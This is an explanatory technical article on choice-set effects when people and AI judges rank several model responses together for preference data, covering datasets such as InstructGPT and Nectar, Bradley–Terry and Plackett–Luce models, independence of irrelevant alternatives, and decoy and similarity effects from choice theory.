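# Choice-set effects when people and AI judges rank several model responses at once

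## Ranking several responses at once, and what a choice-set effect is

A language model that has only learned to continue text from the internet does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers reduce this problem by using preference data, which are records of which responses to a prompt a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid person or an AI judge, meaning another model instructed to rate, compare or rank responses. Judges often see several responses at once. Their preference between two of them may then depend on the others, although the usual training methods assume that it does not.

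*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this process for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI gathered about 33,000 prompts for the ranking stage, sampled several responses to each from its own models, and had about 40 contractors rank them. It used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores one response to a prompt at a time and gives higher scores to responses the contractors would probably have preferred. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Because the reward model replaces the contractors in this stage, a quirk in how they ranked responses can keep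 affecting the training long after they have finished.

### Three ways of asking

In a pointwise rating, the judge scores one response on its own, for instance from 1 to 7. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. In an n-wise ranking, the judge orders three or more responses shown together. The candidate set is the group of responses to one prompt that a judge sees together. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) lists weaknesses of each protocol: ratings lack a standard of comparison and vary between raters, pairwise comparisons require many more judgments as the number of responses grows, and n-wise rankings can be subject to choice-set effects.

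An AI judge usually gets its n-wise task as a listwise prompt, a single message containing all the candidate responses. The prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) is typical. It presents seven responses labeled A to G, asks the judge to list the letters from best to worst, and warns it to ignore the order of presentation, the length of the responses and the names of the assistants.

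Ranking is attractive because it saves time. If a judge ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D, that one ranking contains six pairwise results: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. A ranking of n responses gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so seven responses give 21 and nine give 36. A judge who compared the six pairs one at a time would have to read each of the four responses three times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the reasons for ranking that ordering five responses takes less time than labelling ten pairs. Ouyang and colleagues also chose ranking to collect comparisons faster.

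The six pairs carry less information than six separate judgments, though, because six independent answers could come out in 64 different patterns, and only 24 of those fit a ranking of four. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, because pairs from the same ranking are so strongly correlated. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Training this way still relies on the assumption that a contractor who ranked A above B among nine responses would have ranked them the same way if shown only those two.

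### Who ranks how many

InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. They first went through the responses one by one, scoring each from 1 to 7 and answering a list of yes-or-no questions about it, then dragged all of them into order on a second screen. Scoring the responses first may have made their opinions more stable. The scores were not strictly pointwise ratings, since a contractor scoring the fifth response had already read four others. The instructions encouraged ties, which the developers dropped from the training data.

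Human annotators also ranked whole groups for HPDv2, a dataset of preferences between generated images. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports 107,515 training groups of four images, each ranked by one annotator, and 400 test groups of nine or ten images, each ranked by ten annotators. Each training group yields six pairs, for a total of 645,090 comparisons. Each entry in the published data consists of a prompt, two images and a choice, and the paper lists the format as pairwise comparison. *HPSv3* (2025), which extends the dataset, likewise describes HPDv2 as 798,000 binary preference choices. A reader of only these descriptions would have no reason to suspect that annotators saw at least two other images when they made each choice.

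For *UltraFeedback*, a widely known set of AI judgments, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four models at random from a pool of 17 for each of 63,967 instructions. They asked GPT-4 to score the four responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The output looks like pointwise ratings, but GPT-4 had all four responses in one prompt. They did this to keep GPT-4 from applying a different standard on each call. They also collected an overall score for each response in a separate call. On one of four test sets, a reward model that used the overall scores was 62.0 per cent accurate, against 65.2 per cent for one that used the scores by aspect. Cui and colleagues suggest that the aspect scores may have done better because GPT-4 scored the responses jointly, or because four specific scores measure quality better than one general score, but the comparison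 does not separate these explanations.

Nectar, also from 2023, contains full rankings. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, it has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, which yield 3.8 million pairs. Devine (2024) reports in *Are You Sure?* that GPT-4 ranked each set of seven once. Devine used the same design for Mitsu, a smaller multilingual dataset, but had GPT-4 rank each set five times.

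Newer methods put the ranking inside the training loop. Many of them build on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same prompt several times and the training compares the answers with each other. *GRRM* (2026) defines an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Since the group already exists, a judge can easily be shown all of it at once. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images, a verifier first removes the wrong answers and a judge then ranks the remaining ones in a single pass. On 500 prompts with eight answers each, four reruns of the ranking gave rewards that varied substantially less than those from pointwise scoring. However, every rerun used the same answers, so the test doesn't rule out that a judge would reverse its order of two answers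 if a third one changed.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) similarly has a reward model score all the responses in one pass, by joining them into one long input. With N responses, this can cut computation by a factor of up to N. The model can use earlier responses when scoring each one, but not later ones, so the set and its order together affect the scores.

Robotics researchers have also taken up this practice. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five camera frames of a simulated robot arm at once, by how far the task had progressed. They did not assume that bigger sets are better, because a bigger set is more likely to contain frames that look nearly the same.

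A ranking of several answers does not always require a judge to compare them all at once. *RRC* (2026) also orders all the answers to a prompt, but it builds that order from separate comparisons of two answers at a time.

| Data or method | Judge | Shown together | What the judge returns | Pairs per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | contractors | 4 to 9 texts | a ranking, after individual scores | 6 to 36 |
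| HPDv2, training part (2023) | annotators | 4 images | a ranking | 6 |
| HPDv2, test part (2023) | annotators | 9 or 10 images | a ranking | 36 or 45 |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | 4 texts | scores by aspect | up to 6 |
| Nectar (2023) | GPT-4 | 7 texts | a ranking | 21 |
| Mitsu (2024) | GPT-4 | 7 texts | five rankings | 21 |
| *Prioritizing the Best* | AI judge | up to 8 answers | a ranking | up to 28 |
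| Katkuri and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 5 camera frames | a ranking | 3 to 10 |
| *RRC* | AI judge | 2 answers | the better one | 1 |

### One fixed strength for each response

To turn judgments into scores, developers need a statistical model of how judgments come about. For pairs the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response i a score r_i, and so a strength w_i = exp(r_i), and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

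$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of what is left, and so on. At each step a response's chance is its share of the total strength still in the pool, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. For K responses ranked 1, 2, …, K the probability of the ranking is

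$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \cdots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} w_j}.$$

With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

If three responses have strengths A = 4, B = 2 and C = 1, the total is 7, so A comes first with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. The full ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 × 1, or about 38 per cent. The odds of A rather than B coming first are two to one. Adding a fourth response, D, with strength 3 raises the total to 10 and lowers the chances of A, B and C coming first to 4/10, 2/10 and 1/10. All three chances fall by the same fraction, so the odds of A against B are still two to one. They would be the same if D had strength 300, or if ten more responses were added. The chance that A ranks above B in the full ranking is also unchanged, at 4/6 in every set.

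This invariance is what makes it legitimate to cut a ranking into pairs. InstructGPT's reward model has the Bradley–Terry form. For each pair from a ranking, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the response that ranked higher, y_l the one that ranked lower, and σ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss averages this over all the pairs from the prompt. Switching to Plackett–Luce does not remove the assumption. Katkuri and colleagues fitted both models to rankings of the same kind, one to the whole ranking and the other to its pairs, and both gave competitive results in training the robot arm. In either case each frame gets one number, and neither formula has a place for the company in which the judge saw it.

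### A choice-set effect

Suppose a judge ranks the responses {A, B, C} and puts A above B. With the same prompt and instructions, the judge then ranks {A, B, D} and puts B above A. If replacing C with D caused the reversal, it is a choice-set effect, which is a change in how a judge compares two options caused by the other options shown. Fixed strengths for A and B cannot make A more likely to rank higher in one set and B more likely to rank higher in the other.

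*Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) defines choice-set effects formally for someone who picks one favourite. Let f(S) be the option the person chooses from the set S. Then f exhibits choice-set effects if there are two sets S and T of the same size, both containing the options u and v, with f(S) = u and f(T) = v. The definition can be broader for rankings, where a reversal between fourth and fifth place counts as much as one at the top. A choice-set effect can also change how strongly a judge favours one option without reversing the preference. If a judge prefers A to B 80 times in 100 with C present and 60 times in 100 with D present, A wins most of the time in both cases, but the odds in its favour drop from 4 to 1.5. Research on consumer choice has found several recurring choice-set effects, including the attraction, similarity and compromise effects.

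A judge's preference between two responses can correctly depend on which others are in the set. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) uses the task of picking the median, where the right answer is 5 in {2, 5, 8} but 2 in {2, 5, 1}, even though both sets contain 2 and 5. Something similar can happen when annotators rank answers to ordinary questions. If a judge ranks A above B without noticing that A confidently gives a wrong date, adding a response C with the correct date may reveal the error, and the judge would rightly move A below B. This is still a choice-set effect, and a reward model that scores one response at a time learns only that A beat B in one set and lost to it in another.

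### Position, noise and cycles

Judgments reverse for other reasons as well, and an experiment has to rule these out before it can blame the candidate set.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of its place in the order. Swapping the order can reveal it even when the set stays the same. *OSCAR* (2026) models pairwise judgments with a separate term for the first slot, so that for two responses of equal merit, equal length and no family tie to the judge, the probability of choosing the first is σ(β), where β measures the bias. A β of 0.5 would mean the judge chose the first response 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased judge. In a listwise prompt, position bias is easy to confuse with a choice-set effect, because a response inserted at the top pushes all the others down a place. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 tended to score the first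 and second responses highest, and that Nectar's makers had to work around this bias. A clean test of a choice-set effect therefore swaps C for D in the same slot, or averages over many orders.

Judges also contradict themselves for no apparent reason. In Mitsu, only 8.4 per cent of top-ranked responses came top in all five of GPT-4's rankings, and only 20.2 per cent of bottom-ranked ones came bottom every time, though Devine had set the sampling temperature to zero to suppress randomness. Devine reshuffled the responses for each ranking, and also the order in which GPT-4 had to give its explanations, so these figures reflect both instability and position bias. They contain no choice-set effect, because the seven responses never changed. But instability can easily look like a choice-set effect. A judge who prefers A to B 55 per cent of the time, whatever the other responses are, will give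 opposite answers on two independent occasions 49.5 per cent of the time. A raw count of reversals between {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} therefore means little until one subtracts the noise floor, the rate at which judgments change when nothing relevant has changed. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) measures its effect against such a floor. It also adds images to the set, whereas most earlier work on multimodal judges varied the order, labels or context around a fixed set.

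When different people rank different sets, disagreements between them can also be mistaken for choice-set effects. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. If one person ranks {A, B, C} and another ranks {A, B, D}, differences in taste alone will produce many reversals in the order of A and B.

Cycles are a different kind of inconsistency. A judge who compares three responses in separate pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single ranking fits those answers, but the judge hasn't reversed a preference, because they have seen each pair only once, with no other response present. If the same judge then ranks A, B and C together without ties, the ranking must contradict at least one of the three earlier answers. A judge whose pairwise preferences contain no cycle can still reverse A and B when a third response is added.

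### Two conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

The worked example with strengths 4, 2 and 1 showed a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. In the form associated with the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, it requires the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options to be the same in every set that contains both. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that human preferences for text violate it, because any message has others with virtually the same meaning. Their example is a guess at someone's favourite pet. If the options are "dog" and "cat", with equal strengths, each gets half the choices. If "feline" is added at the same strength, the formula gives each option a third. But in a population split evenly between dog lovers and cat lovers, "dog" would keep its half, and "cat" and "feline" would share the rest.

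Nobody in that population has changed their mind. The odds of "dog" against "cat" rose from 1:1 to 2:1 only because the cat lovers now split their votes. If everyone had given a full ranking, half would still have put "dog" above "cat". So if pooled favourites violate Luce's condition, that is weaker evidence about any single judge than a reversal by that judge would be.

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same name for a condition on voting rules, which combine many individual rankings into one collective ranking. The condition requires that the collective order of A and B depend only on how each voter orders A and B. A rule such as the Borda count can violate it even when every voter is consistent. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B wins by 7 points to 6 over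 A. If the last two voters change their ranking to B, A, C, then A wins by 8 to 7, although no voter has changed their order of A and B.

Preference data can fail both conditions, at different stages. Devine used the Borda count to merge GPT-4's five rankings into one best and one worst response. *RRC* gives higher rewards to answers that beat more of the others in their group. Suppose A beats B but loses to C and D, while B beats both. Then B has two wins and A has one, so B earns the higher reward. If C and D are replaced with two answers that lose to both A and B, A leads by three wins to two. The order of A and B reverses because the reward depends on wins against the whole group, even though the judge sees only two answers at a time and picks A over B in both cases.

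## What choice theory says about adding an option

Choice theory is the study, mainly in economics and psychology, of how choices depend on the available options. Most of its results concern the choice of a single favourite, so they apply directly to first place in a ranking but need further assumptions to apply to lower places. Its basic conditions refer only to observable choices, so researchers can test an AI judge against them as easily as a person.

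### Luce's axiom, regularity and condition alpha

Under Luce's choice axiom, published in 1959, the odds of choosing one response over another are the same in every set that contains both. Any change in those odds beyond the noise floor violates the axiom. Suppose that judges who see only A and B choose A 60 per cent of the time. After a developer adds C, they choose A 45 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C 20 per cent. The odds of A against B drop from 1.5 to about 1.3, which violates the axiom even though judges still choose A more often than B.

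A weaker condition requires only that adding an option not change which of the two original options has the larger share. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, call it order independence and describe it as probably the weakest form of IIA. It holds in the example because A leads B both before and after C is added. It would fail if the shares of A, B and C were 30, 35 and 35.

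Regularity is the condition that adding an option never raises another option's share. In the example, A's share could fall from 60 per cent to any lower figure, but a rise to 65 would violate regularity. Luce's formula implies regularity, since a new response adds its strength to the denominator of every share but only to its own numerator. Regularity doesn't imply Luce's formula, since shares of 30, 35 and 35 satisfy regularity but break both Luce's axiom and order independence.

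Regularity also holds in a much larger family, the random utility models, in which a judge has a value for each response, which may vary between occasions, and picks the response with the highest value. Whenever A has the highest value among A, B and C, it also has a higher value than B, so A must be picked from the pair A and B at least as often as from all three. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, show that this argument applies even to the flexible models that economists built to relax Luce's axiom. A breach of regularity is therefore much stronger evidence of a choice-set effect than a breach of Luce's axiom, because it rules out every model in which the judge's values have the same distribution whatever the set.

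Condition alpha, a name that comes from the economist Amartya Sen, is equivalent to regularity when a judge's choices contain no randomness, so that every probability is 0 or 1. It requires a judge who picks A from a set to also pick A from any subset that contains A. Picking A from {A, B, C} but B from {A, B} breaks the condition.

An experimenter can detect a violation of alpha without showing the judge A and B alone. If a judge picks A from {A, B, C} and B from {A, B, D}, alpha requires the judge to pick A from {A, B} and also to pick B, which is impossible. But a single careless answer can violate alpha, so the useful tests for real judges look at how often each response is picked over many judgments.

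### Adding a copy

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. A music lover choosing between a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and one of the Debussy quartet picks the Beethoven slightly more often. A shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under another conductor. The two Beethoven recordings now split the Beethoven choices, and the Debussy becomes the most popular of the three. Luce's formula can't produce this, because it requires the first Beethoven recording to be chosen more often than the Debussy in every set that contains both. Transport researchers call this the red bus/blue bus problem.

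Suppose judges choose responses A and B equally often, and a developer adds B′, a copy of B. Luce's formula then gives each of the three a one-third chance of being chosen, as it did for "dog", "cat" and "feline".

Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, gives a different result. It treats each response as a set of weighted features, called aspects. The judge picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every response that lacks it, repeating this until one response remains. Aspects that all the remaining responses share eliminate nothing. B and B′ have every aspect in common, so they are always eliminated together. A therefore keeps its half, and the copies get a quarter each, assuming the judge picks between them at random.

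Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, express the two predictions in log-odds, which makes them easy to test. Let L be the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's share. In this example, L is zero before the copy is added. One can then measure how L changes, and whether A does better or worse against B and B′ together than it did against B alone.

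| | A | B | B′ | Change in L | Change in the log-odds of A against both copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – | – |
| Luce's model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −ln 2, about −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | +ln 2, about +0.69 | 0 |

The changes in log-odds are the same if A and B start from unequal shares. A fall of ln 2 halves the odds, and a rise of ln 2 doubles them.

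Near-duplicates are rarely exact copies, and elimination by aspects can give them any result between the two rows. Suppose B and B′ recommend the same plan in different words, while A recommends another plan. A's plan has a weight of 5, the shared plan 6, and the wording of B and of B′ 1 each. Judges who see only A and B choose A with probability 5/12, or 42 per cent. When B′ is added, A's share falls to 5/13, or 38 per cent, and B and B′ get 31 per cent each. B leads A in the pair but trails it in the set of three, so order independence fails, as in Debreu's example.

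If the judge cares only about wording, the shared plan has a weight of 0 and each wording a weight of 7. A still starts at 42 per cent but drops to 5/19, or 26 per cent, as under Luce's formula. Kohli and Jedidi note that, in general, elimination by aspects reduces to Luce's model when each option has one aspect of its own and shares none. So how far a near-duplicate lowers A's chance of being chosen depends on how much of what the judge values differs between the two similar options.

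### Attraction, similarity and compromise

Three other effects need options that differ in at least two ways. Suppose that judges care about accuracy and brevity, and score both from 0 to 10. Response A has 7 for accuracy and 5 for brevity, and B has 4 for accuracy and 8 for brevity. Judges who see only these two split evenly. A developer then adds one of these three responses:

| Added response | Accuracy | Brevity | How it compares | Effect |
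|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 5 | less accurate than A and no briefer; more accurate than B | attraction: A gains |
| S | 8 | 4 | much like A, and about as good | similarity: A loses more than B |
| E | 10 | 2 | more accurate and longer than A | compromise: A becomes the middle response and gains on B |

D is a decoy. It is clearly worse than A, but it is more accurate than B and less brief. If A's share rises from 50 to 58 per cent when D joins the set, regularity fails. If the shares are instead 48 for A, 42 for B and 10 for D, A's share has fallen but has risen relative to B's, so Luce's axiom fails and regularity holds. Rieskamp and colleagues use "attraction effect" only for decoys that merely look much worse than A, and call the effect "asymmetric dominance" when A is at least as good as the decoy in every respect and better in one.

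The similarity effect is a milder form of the near-duplicate problem. If adding S changes the shares to 28 per cent for A, 25 for S and 47 for B, Luce's axiom fails but regularity holds. D and S are both similar to A, but D raises A's share while S lowers it. Responses sampled from one language model often resemble each other in this way, and a small factual error can turn a response that would have lowered A's share into a decoy that raises it.

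Kleinberg and colleagues describe the compromise effect using sets of equal size. People offered products at $10, $15 and $20, with quality rising with price, tend to choose the $15 one. When the prices are $15, $20 and $25, they become more likely to choose the $20 one. A judge of texts might similarly prefer a 100-word response to a 200-word one when the third response has 50 words, and reverse that preference when the third has 400. Kleinberg and colleagues also study the extreme case of a chooser who always takes the option at a fixed place along a scale, such as the middle of three. A judge who always chose the middle length would be perfectly predictable but would have no fixed preference between the 100-word and 200-word responses. That judge would never choose the 50-word or 400-word response from any three of these four.

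Experiments on people have found all three effects, and theorists have offered several explanations.

One explanation is that a judge who can't decide between A and B may look for the choice that is easiest to defend. Adding D gives the judge an argument for A, because A beats D outright and B doesn't. A middle option is also easy to defend, since nobody can call it extreme. This explanation fits a judge who has to write a justification, but it doesn't predict which reasons a judge will find convincing, and it doesn't obviously explain the similarity effect.

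A second explanation is that attribute weights shift. In elimination by aspects, a judge's attention moves at random from one aspect to another. When the judge attends to accuracy, A and S survive and compete with each other, and when the judge attends to brevity, B wins alone, which produces the similarity effect. The model can't account for a decoy raising A's share, because it is a random utility model and so obeys regularity. Rieskamp and colleagues also prove that it can't produce the compromise effect.

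In 1993, Tversky and the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson proposed a theory that adds a bonus to each option for how it compares with the others in the set. The bonus for A against B is A's advantages divided by the sum of its advantages and disadvantages. Disadvantages count for more than advantages of the same size, and large ones count for disproportionately more. Suppose, for simplicity, that a disadvantage counts as the square of the gap. If A leads B by 3 points on accuracy and trails by 3 on brevity, each gets a bonus of 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25.

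With E in the set, A gains another 0.25 from the comparison with E, for a total of 0.50. B and E differ by 6 points on each attribute, so B gains only 6/(6 + 36), or 0.14, for a total of 0.39. A, the middle response, wins because its disadvantages are all small. With D in the set instead, A gains a full point from the comparison with D, where it has no disadvantage, and B gains only 3/(3 + 4), or 0.43, which produces the attraction effect. But adding S raises A's bonus by 0.50 and B's by only 0.20, whereas the similarity effect requires S to hurt A relative to B. Rieskamp and colleagues show that this failure holds in general, not just for these numbers.

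The range account assumes that a judge weighs a difference relative to the range of values in the set. Between A and B alone, accuracy runs from 4 to 7 and brevity from 5 to 8, so each response leads by the full range on one attribute. Adding a longer decoy, with 6 for accuracy and 2 for brevity, extends the brevity range to 2 through 8. B's 3-point lead then covers only half of that range, while A's lead on accuracy still covers the full range, so A should gain. The original D has the same brevity as A and extends neither range, so this account predicts no effect from it. Under the account by reasons, both decoys should help A, so comparing their effects can test the two accounts against each other. The range account also predicts no gain for A from E, which doubles both ranges.

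Decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend introduced, explains all three effects with one mechanism. The judge builds up a running total of preference for each response as attention moves between attributes. Each step also subtracts a share of every rival's total, and the share is larger for more similar rivals. A and S therefore lower each other's totals, which helps B. D does badly and its total turns negative, so subtracting a share of it raises A's total. The theory also predicts that decoys should work better on judges who deliberate longer. However, it is more complicated than the other theories, and developers of reward models usually have only the final ranking, not a record of the deliberation.

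All these theories began as explanations of human choice. An AI judge given a listwise prompt can show the same pattern of choice shares for other reasons, because everything in the prompt can influence its output.

### What has changed when the order changes

An added response can change the recorded preference between A and B in at least three ways, and they call for different treatment.

The population may be mixed, like the dog lovers and cat lovers whose pooled favourites broke Luce's axiom. Rieskamp and colleagues use a similar case to illustrate the mixed logit model, in which each person has their own fixed attribute weights: a new cheap car takes buyers from another cheap car and none from a luxurious one. In such a population, the share of annotators who rank A above B stays the same whatever the developer adds. Mixed tastes therefore can't explain a change in that share beyond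 noise and differences between the groups that saw each set.

A single judge's weights may also shift. If they fluctuate at random, as in elimination by aspects, one judge asked many times produces the same choice shares as a mixed population asked once. Kleinberg and colleagues note that in their models, too, a population with several decision rules is indistinguishable from one person who picks a rule at random each time. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to show the same judge the same sets repeatedly, because pooled favourites look the same in both cases.

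Adding a response may instead change how the judge weighs the criteria. A judge who weighs accuracy and brevity equally gives A and B 6 points each. If the added response draws attention to accuracy and raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.6, A gets 6.2 points and B gets 5.6. A now wins every time, although neither response has changed and the judge has learned nothing new about either. Only this kind of shift can raise A's share and so break regularity.

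The third possibility is that the added response gives the judge information about the others, as when a correct date shows that another response's date is wrong. Suppose a user asks how long a train takes if it leaves at 9.40 and arrives at 13.15. Response A gives 4 hours 35 minutes and sets out its working neatly. Response B explains correctly how to subtract the times but gives no result. A judge who hasn't done the sum values a correct result at 10 points, a correct method without a result at 6 and a wrong result at 0. The judge thinks A has an 80 per cent chance of being right, which makes it worth 8 points, and ranks it above B.

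Response C gives 3 hours 35 minutes and adds a check: three hours after 9.40 is 12.40, and 35 minutes later it is 13.15. The judge follows the check in a few seconds and sees that A is an hour off. If the judge now puts the chance that A is right at 2 per cent, A is worth 0.2 points and drops below B. The judge's values haven't changed, only the estimate of A. The new order is better, and a judge who kept the old one for consistency would be making a mistake.

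The record of these judgments would look the same if C had merely shifted the judge's weights. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In an example that Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave in 1957, a customer orders chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. This breaks condition alpha, but it is sensible if the customer takes the frog's legs as evidence that the kitchen can cook a good steak.

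Norms can make people's choices depend on which other options are available, even when those options provide no new information. Many people will take a slice of cake when two are left but decline it when it is the last one. A developer creates a similar dependence by telling annotators to favour the response that adds something the others lack. Under that instruction, adding a near-duplicate of a response should lower that response's rank.

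An added response can also mislead the judge. If C had contained a wrong answer with a persuasive but faulty check, it could have pushed a correct A below B in the same way. A developer can call a reversal legitimate only after establishing that the added response gave the judge a sound reason to reassess A or B. Developers can verify this for arithmetic or dates. But there may be no answer key for the tone of a condolence letter, and then it is much harder to tell whether a third letter showed the judge a flaw in the first or only made it look worse.

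How to handle contradictory labels depends on which of these cases applies. When C has exposed a real error, the later judgment should replace the earlier one, because averaging the two would keep part of the mistake. When the population is mixed, the average accurately describes the population. When the set has shifted a judge's weights, neither judgment is obviously the real one.

Asking the same judge to rank A and B again without C can help separate the last two sources. A person who learned from C that A is wrong should still rank A lower, while a shift that depends on seeing C should fade. An AI judge retains nothing from the earlier ranking when it is called afresh, so the experimenter would have to give it the relevant fact without the rest of C.

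### Models that let the set matter

Economists have built several models that relax Luce's axiom. The nested logit model sorts options into groups called nests. The odds between two options in the same nest are fixed, but the odds between options in different nests can depend on what else is available. With B and B′ in one nest and A in another, a copy of B need not take anything from A. Rieskamp and colleagues point out a drawback: someone has to define the nests, often ad hoc. The correlated probit model lets the random parts of the options' values be correlated, though Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations. Nested logit, mixed logit and correlated probit are all random utility models, so none of them can represent a decoy that raises A's share. According to Rieskamp and colleagues,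 they can still work well where someone has already removed the obviously deficient options.

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, go further with the context-dependent utility model. In place of one strength for each option, it has a number u_xz for every ordered pair, which measures how much the presence of z raises or lowers the appeal of x. The probability of choosing x from the set S is

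$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z \in S \setminus x} u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp\left(\sum_{z \in S \setminus y} u_{yz}\right)}.$$

Each option's appeal is the sum of the effects that all the others in the set have on it. If z changes the appeal of every rival by the same amount, the formula reduces to Luce's. Uneven effects produce the phenomena that Luce's formula excludes. Suppose A and B have no effect on each other, so each gets a 50 per cent share when only those two are offered. If the decoy D adds 0.5 to A's appeal and nothing to B's, and A and B together lower D's appeal by 3, then A's share rises to 61 per cent, B gets 37 per cent and D gets 2. To represent an exact copy of B, let B and the copy B′ each lower the other's appeal by ln 2 and set all other effects to zero. A then gets one half and B and B′ get a quarter each, as in elimination by aspects.

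The context-dependent model is more flexible than Luce's, so it needs more data. For ten options, Luce's model has 9 free parameters, the context-dependent model has 89, and a model with no restrictions, in which every set has its own probabilities, has 4,097. The context-dependent model has far fewer parameters than the unrestricted one because it assumes that effects come from single options and add up. It therefore cannot represent cases in which C and D change the judgment between A and B only when both are present.

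Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size can't determine the model's parameters. In their example, three options are chosen 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the time. Under Luce's axiom the first option must beat the second by 8 to 1 in a pair, but without the axiom any result in the pair is compatible with those shares. So if judges always pick one favourite from four responses, no amount of that data can determine how they would choose from two. Choices from all the sets of two different sizes are enough to determine the parameters, provided that at least one of the sizes is neither two nor the full number of options.

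The model also gives a test of Luce's axiom, because it contains Luce's model as a special case. An analyst fits both models and checks whether the richer one fits better than chance would explain. In simulated data that obeyed the axiom, this test wrongly rejected it slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, as it should at the usual threshold. A similar test based on the unrestricted model wrongly rejected the axiom far too often.

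*Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) applies the formula to rankings through contextual repeated selection, in which the judge repeatedly picks a favourite from the options that remain. The Plackett–Luce model is a special case. In the general model, each choice changes the context for the next, because the chosen option no longer affects the appeal of the others. A ranking of four responses counts as a choice from four, a choice from three and a choice from two, so full rankings provide data on sets of different sizes even if every judge sees the same number of responses.

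This model predicted unseen rankings better than Plackett–Luce did on election ballots, sushi preferences, race results and search results. The two predicted first place about equally well, and the gain came from the places just below it. Those places matter for preference data because most pairs in a ranking don't involve the winner. The better predictions don't prove that individual judges changed their minds with the set, because Plackett–Luce can also fit badly when the data mix political factions or groups with different tastes. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander designed the model partly for such data.

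Extending a choice model to rankings requires two assumptions that are questionable when the options are long texts. The first is that a response stops affecting the judge once it has been ranked. But the response usually stays on the screen or in the prompt, and a correct answer ranked first can still help the judge notice errors in the answers below it. The second is that the judge ranks from best to worst. If the judge instead eliminates the worst response first, then the next worst, the same choice formula generally produces a different distribution of rankings.

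The model also assumes that each successive choice depends only on which responses remain. With A, B and the exact copy B′, A comes first half the time and B a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter, B′ comes first and the judge then chooses between A and B with even odds. A therefore ranks above B 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when the judge sees only the pair. But a judge who had just put B′ first would be more likely to put its copy second. In a population split evenly between people who prefer A and people who prefer B, A would rank above B exactly half the time, with or without the copy.

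## Experiments on people choosing between products, shapes and gambles

By the early 1980s researchers broadly agreed that a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. In a 1963 experiment with gambles by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, people's choices violated Luce's axiom but not regularity, and Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no data had contradicted. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Huber, Payne and Puto set out to contradict regularity by adding a decoy.

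### Dominated decoys and middle options

In one experiment, 153 business students chose between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while its competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy that was clearly worse than one of the two options, called the target, but not the other. The decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, ranging from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, which violates regularity, the principle that adding an option cannot increase the share of an existing one.

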